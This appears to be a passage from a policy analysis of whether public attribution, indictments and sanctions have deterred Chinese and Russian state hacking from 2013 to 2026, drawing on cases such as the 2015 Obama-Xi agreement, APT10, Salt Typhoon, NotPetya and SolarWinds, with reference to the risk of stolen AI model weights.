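The text contains no admission of past theft, which made it easier for Xi to accept. It also sets no penalty and provides no means of verification beyond the meetings. When he announced the agreement, Obama separately threatened sanctions against hackers who persisted (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

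The commitment did not cover spying for national security, and the boundary was unclear. In an earlier article, Goldsmith and Williams doubted that the two countries had ever agreed on what the phrase about competitive advantages meant, given how differently they think about companies and national security. A stolen AI model would fall near that boundary, since both a company and an intelligence service could use it.

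### What FireEye counted

Most claims about the agreement's effect go back to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, a security company that by then owned Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it found 262 network compromises, defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. The United States accounted for 182 of them, and 25 other countries for the other 80. The data came from FireEye's own investigations, its monitoring service and its products on customers' networks, so its findings depended partly on who its customers were.

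FireEye's monthly count of compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber-espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) puts the count just after the agreement at about ten a month. The count covers active compromises, so an intrusion that lasted half a year probably appears in six monthly figures. That would explain how a single month could include more than 70 of the 262. The count could also fall because victims removed intruders, not only because fewer broke in.

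FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, so it was already under way when Xi visited. FireEye also saw a further drop just before the visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. American intelligence officials largely agreed, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016).

The blog emptywheel raised two objections to the data. First, companies often discover an intrusion months or years late, so the most recent counts might rise as more victims called FireEye in. If intruders still stayed for about a year on average, as Mandiant had found, the counts for early 2016 were provisional. This objection is weaker for late 2014, well over a year before FireEye published. Second, emptywheel pointed out that FireEye did not separate commercial theft from political spying, although the agreement covered only commercial theft. This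 objection is harder to answer, and FireEye itself admitted that some stolen data, such as navigation technology, could serve either purpose.

Intrusions continued after the agreement, with 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In several cases, FireEye saw no theft. Three groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, apparently without taking anything. A group that had first broken into an American software company in 2012 returned in early 2016 and looked at files on the same navigation project, but did not take them. The intruders may have been complying with the agreement, which forbids theft but not entry, or they may have been waiting to steal later. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that a senior American official was not ready to say that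 China was complying.

### Evidence that the thefts continued

CrowdStrike, a rival of FireEye, had announced in October 2015 that hackers tied to the Chinese government were still targeting American companies. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) reports that they tried to hack at least seven of CrowdStrike's American customers, five technology companies and two drug makers, in the three weeks after the agreement. Addady (2015) counted 11 attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline, the first on the day after the agreement was announced.

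CrowdStrike blocked the attempts, so nobody could see what the intruders would have taken. PBS noted that the company did not explain in detail how it had traced them to China, and its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch told eWEEK that he had no specific information on the chain of command. Three weeks is also a short time for an order to reach dozens of army units and contractors. The findings are compatible with FireEye's, because CrowdStrike counted attempts while FireEye counted only successes. Without a figure for the weeks before the agreement, we can't tell whether 11 attempts was a rise or a fall.

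CrowdStrike's *An End to "Smash-and-Grab" and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* (2017) reported that Chinese hackers, who before 2016 had typically copied whatever they could reach, were now searching for particular people and words. The victims in these cases were think tanks and other non-profit organisations, which an intelligence service might watch without breaking the 2015 promise. But CrowdStrike also saw the overall pace of Chinese intrusions increase during 2017, and ranked China as the most active state in its data for the first half of 2018.

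The US Trade Representative's office reached a harsher conclusion in March 2018. It found that the Chinese government had conducted and supported intrusions into American commercial networks for over a decade, according to a passage quoted in Asia Times. The White House (2018) cited this finding when it ordered action on tariffs. In November, the office added that the thefts had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The office was making a case for tariffs, and its November comparison went back only to March. Its findings contradict the claim that China kept its promise, but they do not rule out a large fall in thefts in 2014 and 2015.

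### Four explanations for the fall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi announces a drive against corrupt officials |
| February 2013 | Mandiant names Unit 61398 |
| April 2014 | FireEye counts more than 70 active compromises |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five officers |
| Mid-2014 | FireEye's count begins to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order |
| August 2015 | Newspapers report that sanctions are in preparation |
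| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement; the count soon stands at about ten |
| December 2015 | Xi's reorganisation of the PLA gives cyber operations the rank of a military branch |
| May 2016 | FireEye counts fewer than five |

The start of the decline closely matches the timing of the charges, but the pattern is odd if the charges caused it. They named five men from one unit, while the decline extended across many groups, and FireEye found no sign that the groups had changed course together. Some stopped attacking American targets, some replaced tools that researchers had exposed, and one kept breaking into chemical companies with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. If Beijing had responded to the charges with a general order, the groups should have behaved more uniformly.

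The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, since the order that made sanctions possible was only issued in April 2015. The threat much better explains the agreement, because Chinese negotiators acted within four weeks of the newspaper reports. The further drop before Xi's visit came in the same weeks. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant and later head of FireEye, listed the threat among several causes that had "all contributed to a positive result". The charges may have led Beijing to expect something worse, in which case the fear of sanctions began in 2014, but the public evidence for this is thin.

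Xi's domestic reforms offer a third explanation. His campaign against corruption included a crackdown on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own ends, and hackers who stole for private customers after hours would have been an obvious target. This would explain a large but uneven decline, with freelancers stopping while groups on official business carried on. But a campaign that lasted several years would fit a decline starting at almost any time. Xi also did not intend his military reforms to reduce hacking. FireEye thought they were meant to centralise cyber operations and support greater use of them, and the main reorganisation came when the count was already low.

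Finally, the hackers may have become harder to detect. The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* describes how contractors can hide a government's role. Goldsmith and Williams think the two most likely causes of the apparent slowdown are better concealment and Xi's crackdown on freelancing. Reports of more selective theft in 2017 support the concealment explanation, but in October 2015, after most of the fall had already happened, Alperovitch said the hackers were using the same infrastructure as before, with little change in technique. Concealment may therefore better explain why the count stayed low than why it fell.

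The charges and the domestic crackdown remain the main possible explanations for the 2014 decline. The two overlapped, so FireEye's figures cannot separate their effects. FireEye did not try to, and attributed the decline to both, along with the wider exposure of Chinese operations.

### Goldsmith and Williams against the indictments

In December 2018, prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers. Days later, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, and Robert Williams of Yale called the indictment strategy "a magnificent failure", at least judging by the public record and the strategy's own stated aims.

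Their main argument was that small penalties for individual hackers seemed unlikely to change the decisions of a government that gains so much from the thefts. An indicted hacker loses the freedom to travel and may be embarrassed, while China gains commercial secrets worth billions of dollars and data on American citizens. They also pointed out that indictments from 2017 and 2018 described thefts that took place after Xi's promise. They cited the breach of the Marriott hotel chain as well, but this example is less convincing because records of who stayed where are just what an ordinary intelligence service wants.

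They also argued that accusation without punishment can do harm. It exposes intelligence methods and shows other states that the United States did little about the theft, which may encourage them to try it themselves. As an example, they cited a Washington Post report that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had that month blocked sanctions meant to accompany the new charges, for fear of upsetting trade talks. More than three years after Obama's order, the United States had used cyber sanctions against Iran, North Korea and Russia, but never against China for commercial theft.

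Defenders of the charges mostly replied that nobody had expected charges alone to work. FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019) reported that a Justice Department official made this argument the following month. Hinck and Maurer wrote in Lawfare that John Carlin, who had led the department's national security division when it charged the five officers, defended charges as part of a package of measures. Bund (2020) argued in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that prosecutors now wrote indictments for several audiences besides China's leaders. Williams remained unconvinced, writing in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* that state-sponsored theft had not meaningfully diminished.

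Bund's reply may justify the indictments, but for purposes other than deterring Beijing. Carlin's reply is more relevant to deterrence, and Goldsmith had made a similar point himself. In Lawfare the day after the 2014 charges, he suggested that they could be read as a deliberate increase in pressure, which would work only if Washington kept up its resolve. The two sides also measure success differently. Goldsmith and Williams object that the agreement required the thefts to stop, and they never came close to stopping. Someone who expects deterrence only to make theft rarer could call it a success if American pressure cut thefts by even half.

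### Attribution with and without an economic threat

Mandiant's report is the closest this case comes to a test of attribution alone, because the evidence was detailed and public and no penalty came with it. Fourteen months later, FireEye was still counting more than 70 active compromises a month. The report did have an indirect effect if FireEye is right that such exposure gave the American government the political support to confront China. The charges added a small penalty for a few individuals, and their effect is hard to distinguish from that of Xi's crackdown.

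The strongest result followed the threat to sanction companies. Washington had already attributed the thefts, and the threat added a large potential penalty when Xi wanted a successful visit. He could avoid the sanctions by making the promise, and he did so within a month. How much the promise changed is uncertain, because most of the decline came before it. The threat also seems to have lost credibility over time. When American officials concluded that the thefts had increased again, the Treasury held back sanctions tied to a specific theft. The United States did impose tariffs, but for several reasons, including the trade deficit, so Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that ending the thefts would end the tariffs.

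A similar threat over stolen weights would have to prevent more intrusions than the one in 2015 did. Thirteen groups were still entering corporate networks after the agreement. Fewer intrusions mean smaller losses for a company that loses designs every month, but a single theft of weights is enough to give the thief the model. The 2015 threat also relied on pressure on firms with business in America. It would have done little to deter an army unit that wanted a model for its own use, and the agreement did not forbid that kind of theft.

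## Chinese state hacking since 2018

The five officers whom prosecutors charged in 2014 were soldiers. Since then, the United States has increasingly accused the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, and the private companies that hack for it. Using contractors makes the ministry harder to punish, because it can hire another company if one gets into trouble. But contractors also leave behind contracts and price lists, and some of their employees travel abroad.

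### APT10 and the service providers

The indictment that prompted Goldsmith and Williams's criticism in December 2018 charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, members of a group that security companies call APT10. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the ministry's bureau there. From about 2006 the group allegedly broke into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies and took hundreds of gigabytes of data.

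From about 2014 the hackers also targeted managed service providers, which run other companies' computers. They disguised their software as ordinary system files and stole administrators' passwords, which let them move from the provider's network into its clients' networks. They copied the data they wanted into encrypted archives, which they moved to the machines of the provider or another client before sending them out. If someone stole model weights this way, the developer's records might show only a transfer to a trusted supplier.

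Prosecutors said that Zhu and Zhang had registered the group's internet infrastructure, that Zhu had recruited other hackers and that Zhang had tested its malicious software. They named no company that had used the stolen data. The newsletter Sinocism noted that there had been talk of sanctions and of naming the state-owned firms that benefited, but neither came. Asked about Mnuchin's reported veto, a Treasury spokesman told Bloomberg that such decisions had nothing to do with trade (*Hacking Case Adds to Trump's China Campaign and Trade Deal Risks*). Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bloomberg that the charges put no economic or political pressure on China. Both defendants lived in China. In July 2020 the European Union sanctioned Zhang and the company.

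APT10 kept hacking after the indictment. Symantec's *Japan-Linked Organizations Targeted in Long-Running and Sophisticated Attack Campaign* describes intrusions from October 2019 to October 2020 against companies, many of them linked to Japan, in as many as 17 regions. The hackers stayed in some networks for almost a year and again targeted service providers, the method the indictment had described in detail. Symantec had only medium confidence that the hackers were APT10, based mainly on similarities in how they disguised their code. But Symantec's *Cicada* describes another campaign, from mid-2021 to February 2022, that had a wider range of targets and used tools that Symantec believed only APT10 used.

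In the first campaign, the hackers used a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access) that Symantec had not seen them use before. Exposure may have forced them to build it, or they may have built it anyway. They kept using their best-known method of breaking in after the charges.

### The Exchange intrusions and an arrest in Milan

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, a widely used email program, to break into thousands of organisations. They installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. The FBI later put the number of American victims at more than 12,700.

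According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Microsoft disclosed the campaign and released patches in March. In April the Justice Department, with a court's permission, removed web shells from hundreds of computers whose owners had not done so. The United States and its partners did not blame the MSS until July, and they imposed no sanctions when they did. The patches and the removal of the web shells did most to limit the damage, and neither depended on the attribution.

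Four years later, in July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, an alleged contractor, as he got off a plane from China (Justice Department, *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*). Italy extradited him in April 2026, and his American lawyer told TechCrunch that he had pleaded not guilty to all charges (*Hacker who allegedly carried out cyberattacks for China is extradited to US*). His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large.

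The evidence against Xu is unusually specific about who gave the orders. Prosecutors allege that on 19 February 2020 he told an officer of the ministry's Shanghai bureau that he had broken into a Texas university's network, and that three days later the officer told him to open specific mailboxes belonging to scientists working on Covid-19. If prosecutors can prove these exchanges, they will have connected Xu to the state, which network forensics alone usually cannot do.

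Secrecy probably helped the authorities catch Xu. The Justice Department unsealed the indictment only after his arrest, so he had no public warning against flying to Milan. Zhu and Zhang of APT10 had had such a warning since 2018. Publicly naming a hacker may deter others a little, but it greatly reduces the chance of arresting him. A sealed indictment avoids that problem but deters nobody until the government unseals it. Xu's arrest does, however, give any contractor who has worked for the ministry reason to wonder whether he has been secretly indicted too.

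The arrest came too late to have affected what the group did in between. In March 2025 Microsoft, which had renamed the group Silk Typhoon, reported that the group was breaking into technology suppliers to get into their customers' systems.

### APT31 and the first joint sanctions

In March 2024 the American government charged seven alleged members of APT31, another group working for the MSS. Prosecutors said it had spent about 14 years hacking politicians, companies and critics of the Chinese government. It sent more than 10,000 emails that appeared to come from news organisations or journalists, each with a hidden tracking link. When a recipient opened an email, the link sent the hackers details of the person's location and devices, which they could use to target a home router or a phone.

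Sanctions came with the charges, unlike in the APT10 case. The United States and Britain froze any assets of two of the men and of a Wuhan company that American officials called a front for the ministry. Such a company probably owned little in either country. The sanctions did not apply to the ministry itself. There was also no obvious commercial beneficiary to punish, because much of the hacking was political.

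APT31 seems to have kept hacking despite the sanctions against it. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under American sanctions, reported in November 2025 that the group had broken into Russian technology firms during 2024 and 2025. This is poor evidence on whether the charges protected Americans, since a group under pressure in one country might turn to another.

### i-Soon's price list

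Much of what outsiders know about the contractors comes from a leak in early 2024, when somebody published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. The files listed scores of contracts with the police, the intelligence service and the army, according to a CNN report published by KVIA. American investigators could rarely obtain, let alone publish, such direct evidence that Chinese agencies paid for hacking.

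In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 people as part of an effort to "disrupt and deter" them. Eight worked for i-Soon, two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and two allegedly belonged to a group called APT27. According to Tabnak's *آمریکا ۱۲ تبعهٔ چینی را بهحملات سایبری متهم کرد*, an Iranian news report, i-Soon allegedly charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into and supplied at least 43 branches of the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security. The US Treasury sanctioned some of the people and companies involved, and the State Department offered rewards of up to $10 million. None of the 12 was under arrest at the time, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers who targeted key US infrastructure charged by Justice Department*.

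i-Soon sometimes hacked to order and sometimes stole first and looked for a buyer afterwards. The Justice Department describes the contractors around Xu in a similar way, adding that they sold data to third parties when the government did not want it. A model's weights could leave a developer by the same route. Beijing might then buy a theft it had never ordered, and a threat directed at the ministry would have reached the thief only if the ministry had told its contractors what not to steal.

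It is hard to say how the charges affected i-Soon, because the leak had exposed its clients and methods a year earlier and could have caused any loss of business.

In November 2026 the White House publicised charges against 12 Chinese hackers and law enforcement officers. Tabnak identifies this as the March 2025 case. EconoTimes' *White House Says Department of Justice Charged 12 Chinese Hackers* reported the statement without names or dates, so readers could easily mistake it for a new case.

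### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

A defender of attribution can object that Beijing might have hoped to keep its role in doubt in all these cases, but that is much harder to argue about Volt Typhoon, a group that broke into American power, water, transport and communications networks. Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies exposed the group in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies saw little intelligence value in many of these networks and concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis.

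The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The American officials present took the remarks as an acknowledgement and a warning. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Beijing has never confirmed it. If the report is accurate, both governments knew that China was responsible, and each was aware that the other knew.

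The hacking continued. In April 2026, American agencies and their partners in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere issued another warning, reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). They said that Volt Typhoon and a second group, Flax Typhoon, were using networks of hijacked home and office devices to spy and steal data, and described such networks as a cheap, low-risk and deniable way to operate.

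This is strong evidence that attribution alone does not deter. It is weaker evidence about attribution backed by punishment, because by the time of the Geneva meeting the United States had not publicly charged or sanctioned anyone over Volt Typhoon. The FBI had removed the group's software from hundreds of routers, but that is denial rather than punishment.

This case also differs from weight theft because the attacker may have wanted the victim to know about the intrusion. If China meant its access to American power stations to discourage Washington from defending Taiwan, the access worked better as a threat once Washington had found it. Florian Egloff, a researcher at ETH Zurich, writes more generally that some states may see public recognition as useful (*Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*). A state that has stolen a model has much less reason to want its victim to find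 out, so exposure might hurt it more.

### Salt Typhoon and the sanctions that never came

Salt Typhoon is a closer parallel to weight theft because its purpose was to steal information. The group broke into American telephone companies, where it could collect call records, and reportedly reached the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. In January 2025, the Biden administration sanctioned a company in Sichuan over the intrusions. That August, agencies from 13 countries named this company and two others in an advisory, said they supplied China's military and intelligence services, and described the hackers' techniques in enough detail for network engineers to search for them.

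By then few people outside China seriously disputed who was responsible, but it was unclear whether anyone would punish the Ministry of State Security. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted a plan to sanction the ministry to avoid endangering the trade truce that Trump and Xi had reached in October. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and a Treasury spokesperson declined to comment on it to Axios (*How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*, 2025).

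The March 2025 charges covered the breach of the Treasury Department and the August advisory dealt with Salt Typhoon, so Axios overstated the case when it wrote that the administration had not publicly responded to any of the past year's Chinese attacks. But neither response penalized the Chinese state in the way the shelved sanctions might have.

If the report is right, Washington held back from sanctions even though it was nearly certain who was responsible. The simplest explanation is that officials expected sanctions to leave the United States worse off, a possibility that the Baliga model leaves out. China had agreed to delay restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and could reinstate those restrictions. The ministry probably had little property in America to freeze, so sanctions would have been mainly a signal. If so, Washington judged that the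 signal was not worth the risk, and better evidence would not have changed its decision.

Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took a milder view. He told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down their criticism of China during economic talks, and that the United States could still use charges, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations. He thought the decision would be unfortunate if it proved to be more than a short-term tactic.

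### What the trade truce stopped

It lasted at least into the following year, and it spread beyond hacking cases. Alper (2026), in *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit*, reported in February that the administration had shelved several measures meant to keep Chinese technology out of American networks, including a ban on China Telecom's US operations and restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres. After the truce, according to two of her sources, leaders told the office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The Commerce Department replied that it was still using its powers to address such risks. A senior official had also reportedly been slow to advance the measures for much of 2025, so the truce was not the only obstacle.

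Other action against Chinese hackers went ahead.

| Date | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Sanctions on the MSS over Salt Typhoon | Reportedly on hold |
| February 2026 | Limits on Chinese telecoms companies and data-centre equipment | On hold |
| April 2026 | Multinational advisory on hijacked devices | Went ahead |
| April 2026 | Extradition of Xu Zewei | Went ahead |
| August 2026 | Seizure of a hacking platform's internet domains | Went ahead |
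| October 2026 | Seizure of seven more domains | Went ahead |

The August seizure came shortly before Xi was due to visit the United States, as Financial News noted in *Ahead of Xi Jinping's Visit to the U.S* (2026). So the talks did not stop American investigators from acting, but they did restrain economic measures, the kind of threat that had worked best in 2015. Ten years later, Beijing could threaten export restrictions of its own, and Washington was more anxious than Beijing to avoid a confrontation.

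The loss of the restrictions on data-centre equipment is different because they were a form of denial, intended partly to prevent theft of intellectual property. Critics told Alper that without them American data centres would be more exposed just as companies were building many more for AI. Denial can therefore also depend on a government's willingness to annoy an opponent, at least when it consists of banning the opponent's products, but an AI developer can tighten its own access controls without relying on that willingness.

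### China's replies

China has denied nearly every accusation. When prosecutors charged the APT10 hackers in 2018, Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, predicted that detailed allegations and allies' supporting statements would make it hard for China to "feign ignorance" (Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). The same day, China's foreign ministry called the claims "baseless" and told Washington to withdraw the charges to avoid serious damage to relations. In October 2026 its spokeswoman Mao Ning was still dismissing American claims as politically motivated misinformation.

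A second reply is to ask for proof. After the APT31 charges, the ministry said that tracing cyberattacks is complex and that accusers need adequate and objective evidence. This standard is reasonable, but it is also convenient for China because meeting it may expose the accusers' secret sources. Egloff argues that governments make joint accusations partly because several signatures can make a claim more credible when its evidence stays secret.

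American mistakes make the demand more persuasive. In August 2026 the Justice Department announced that Chinese hackers had claimed victims across the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. Two days later it issued a corrected version, which called these bodies targets and said that the hackers had breached only some of the organisations on its list (Stanciuc 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). The FBI agent's sworn statement had distinguished victims from targets from the start. It listed three national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health as victims, but the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA only as targets, according to CBS 58's *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*. The mistake was in the announcement, but that is what foreign governments and the public read. Claiming that someone had stolen a model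 when investigators could show only an attempt would do the same kind of damage.

China has also begun to accuse the United States in much the same way. A Chinese government computer security centre published several reports in 2024 claiming that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as agents of the US National Security Agency (NSA), accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games and offered a reward for information. That October the MSS accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

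Outsiders have not been able to confirm these claims, and the Chinese authorities have generally published less checkable evidence than Mandiant did in 2013. But even if the accusations are unconvincing abroad, Beijing can use them to present state hacking as something both powers do, which is broadly true of espionage, and so weaken the argument that China deserves punishment for it. American officials probably regard the Harbin wanted notice as a nuisance, and officials in Beijing may see American indictments the same way.

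### What exposure achieves when it does not deter

Deterrence is only one purpose of a public accusation. Egloff distinguishes the short-term use of disrupting a particular operation from slower efforts to establish rules of behaviour and build international law. An exposed group has to find out how its operation leaked and may have to replace its tools, which can be slow and expensive. Defenders also react faster. The NSA found that security teams fixed a flaw sooner when it told them that a specific adversary was already exploiting it.

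The clearest recent example is Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company that American officials link to Flax Typhoon. In September 2024 the FBI dismantled a network of more than 200,000 infected devices that investigators connected to the company. The US Treasury sanctioned it in January 2025, and Britain followed in December. The company denied wrongdoing. In October 2026 the FBI seized seven internet domains tied to two more of the company's alleged hacking tools, but the Justice Department announced no criminal charges, according to The Tribune (*US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*).

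Those tools had outlasted the takedown and the sanctions. *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026) reports that investigators found a server hosting one of them in March 2026 and could still reach a login page for the other in September. About 20 Taiwanese universities were confirmed victims of the tool with the login page. A working login page does not show how active the hackers were, and losing 200,000 devices must have set them back somewhat. The FBI claimed only that it was making the company's work harder, which is a fair description. A firm whose main customers are Chinese security agencies can keep most of its income even if it loses access to the American financial system.

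Such measures are most useful against hackers who need to come back. Removing a web shell or blocking a server interrupts an intruder who reads new email every day, and a published list of the intruder's tools may protect the next target. These measures would help an AI developer less if it learned of the intrusion after its weights had been stolen, although its competitors could use the warning to check their own networks.

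## Russian military and foreign intelligence hacking after public attribution

The United States held back from sanctioning China's Ministry of State Security, apparently in part because it feared losing a trade truce. It has less trade to lose with Russia, and since 2016 the United States and its allies have repeatedly penalised two Russian intelligence services. The GRU, which belongs to the armed forces, steals information but also leaks it, wipes computers and cuts off electricity. The SVR, the civilian foreign intelligence service, mainly spies and tries to go unnoticed. Stealing model weights would look more like the SVR's work, but the GRU has been punished more.

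### The GRU from the 2016 election to NotPetya

In 2016 GRU hackers broke into the networks of the Democratic National Committee and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee. According to *Profile* (2025), a factsheet from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), they used a program called X-Agent to copy documents, which later appeared online. In late December, after the election, Barack Obama sanctioned the GRU, four of its officers, Russia's domestic security service (the FSB) and three companies. He also expelled 35 Russian officials.

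The American response to Russian interference in the 2016 election, which included sanctions, was larger than any earlier response to Chinese hacking. Within five months, the GRU again stole and leaked emails to interfere in an election. It broke into the email of Emmanuel Macron's campaign and leaked more than 21,000 messages two days before the French presidential election. The sanctions had not deterred the GRU from using this method again, though Moscow may not have seen them as a warning about a French election.

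In June 2017 the GRU's Unit 74455 released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself from Ukraine and destroyed data around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost its most important systems for about a week. Baram's *Indicting Russia's Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* puts worldwide losses at $10 billion.

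Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack in February 2018, almost eight months after it happened, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions in March. But the GRU had already been under American sanctions for more than a year, so freezing its assets again had little further effect.

### A false flag at the Winter Olympics

Six days before the NotPetya announcement, Unit 74455 attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Games. American prosecutors later described the attack as retaliation for a doping penalty that barred Russian athletes from competing under their own flag.

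The hackers posed as North Koreans and Chinese, partly by making their code resemble tools that North Korean hackers had used. But researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that a hidden record of how the program was built did not match the rest of the code, which suggested that someone had copied the record from a North Korean tool. By the end of February, American officials had told the Washington Post that the GRU was responsible.

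The disguise lasted about two weeks, although prosecutors did not bring charges until October 2020. When it failed, the GRU lost a deception that had taken some effort to prepare, and investigators probably became more suspicious of North Korean traces in later attacks. Prosecutors also linked the operation to NotPetya by accusing two officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of writing parts of both programs. Neither can now travel safely to a country that might extradite him. Unit 74455 had already disrupted the ceremony before the disguise failed, and there is little sign that it lost anything it needed for its work.

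### Charges, sanctions and war

In July 2018 the United States charged 12 GRU officers over the 2016 election. One of them, Anatoliy Kovalev, was also among the six officers charged in the October 2020 case. The acts alleged in that case run to October 2019 and include an attempt that year to break into the Georgian parliament's network. Kovalev's unit therefore continued hacking for at least a year after prosecutors first charged some of its members.

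Exposure did not necessarily end an officer's career. In April 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four GRU officers who had come to The Hague to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which was investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The expulsion also disrupted their plan to target a Swiss laboratory next. But in 2025 Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, counted two of them, Aleksey Morenets and Yevgeniy Serebriakov, among the GRU's leadership.

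The Congressional Research Service (2021) reports that observers see the GRU's hackers as willing to run brazen operations, sometimes with questionable secrecy. Such a service has less to fear from exposure than one that relies on secrecy, but some of its newer recruits may have more to lose. Computer Weekly describes the hackers in GRU Unit 29155 as probably junior officers who sometimes rely on criminals. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* reports that the unit worked with a company called Impuls to recruit from Russian universities. A student choosing a career might care more than an established officer about losing the chance to work abroad.

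Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made restraint less likely. Unit 29155 had just used WhisperGate, a program that destroys data, against more than 70 Ukrainian government systems. In December 2023, according to Ukraine's security service, Unit 74455 disabled the country's largest telephone company, which had 24 million customers. Unit 26165 broke into cameras at ports, stations and border crossings in Ukraine, Moldova and 11 NATO countries to track aid deliveries. In September 2025 Unit 74455 wiped a Ukrainian grain company's computers, according to research by the security company ESET, reported in The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*.

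Britain also continued to impose sanctions, on three GRU units and 18 officers in July 2025 and on eight more officers that December. The July list included Kovalev, according to a notice from the Government of Jersey (2025), seven years after his first American indictment. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned three senior GRU leaders as part of a package covering 24 people and organisations, while the European Union penalised nine people and four organisations. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), claims that the measures significantly increased the consequences for Russia. But Poland's foreign intelligence chief, Paweł Szota, said that Russia keeps "pushing red lines" because it faces few consequences for doing so, as quoted in Grosswald's *EU Names FSB Centre 16 for a Decade of Cyber Sabotage*.

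Szota's view fits the logic of deterrence better. Britain alone had by then sanctioned more than 3,400 targets over the war, and Russia could expect most of these sanctions to stay in place even if its hackers stopped.

### How FireEye found the SolarWinds intrusion

The SVR's best-known operation came to light after the security company FireEye investigated an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. More than 100 FireEye staff worked on the case, and on 8 December the company announced that a highly sophisticated attacker, probably a state, had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences.

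FireEye then traced the intrusion to SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many organisations used to manage their networks. The hackers had inserted malicious code into Orion, so customers who installed an official update also installed a backdoor for the SVR. American government auditors dated the first breach of SolarWinds to January 2019, almost two years before FireEye's discovery, according to Potomac Officers Club's *GAO Reports on Federal Agencies' Response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange Breaches*.

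Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, told senators that the SolarWinds hackers' malware lay dormant for 11 days after it entered a network (Roll Call, *Lawmakers urge breach notification law in wake of Russia SolarWinds hack*, 2021). The hackers then stole passwords and digital keys, he said, which let them move around as if they were legitimate users, and they probably took emails and documents. They also took source code from some victims. They compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the government's multibillion-dollar security effort had failed to detect the hack before FireEye did (Washington Times, 2021).

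Identifying the hackers took longer. CyberScoop reports that FireEye suspected Russia because of how carefully the hackers collected data, the keywords they searched for and the type of breach. On 15 April 2021 the White House blamed the SVR, saying that American intelligence agencies had high confidence in this judgement.

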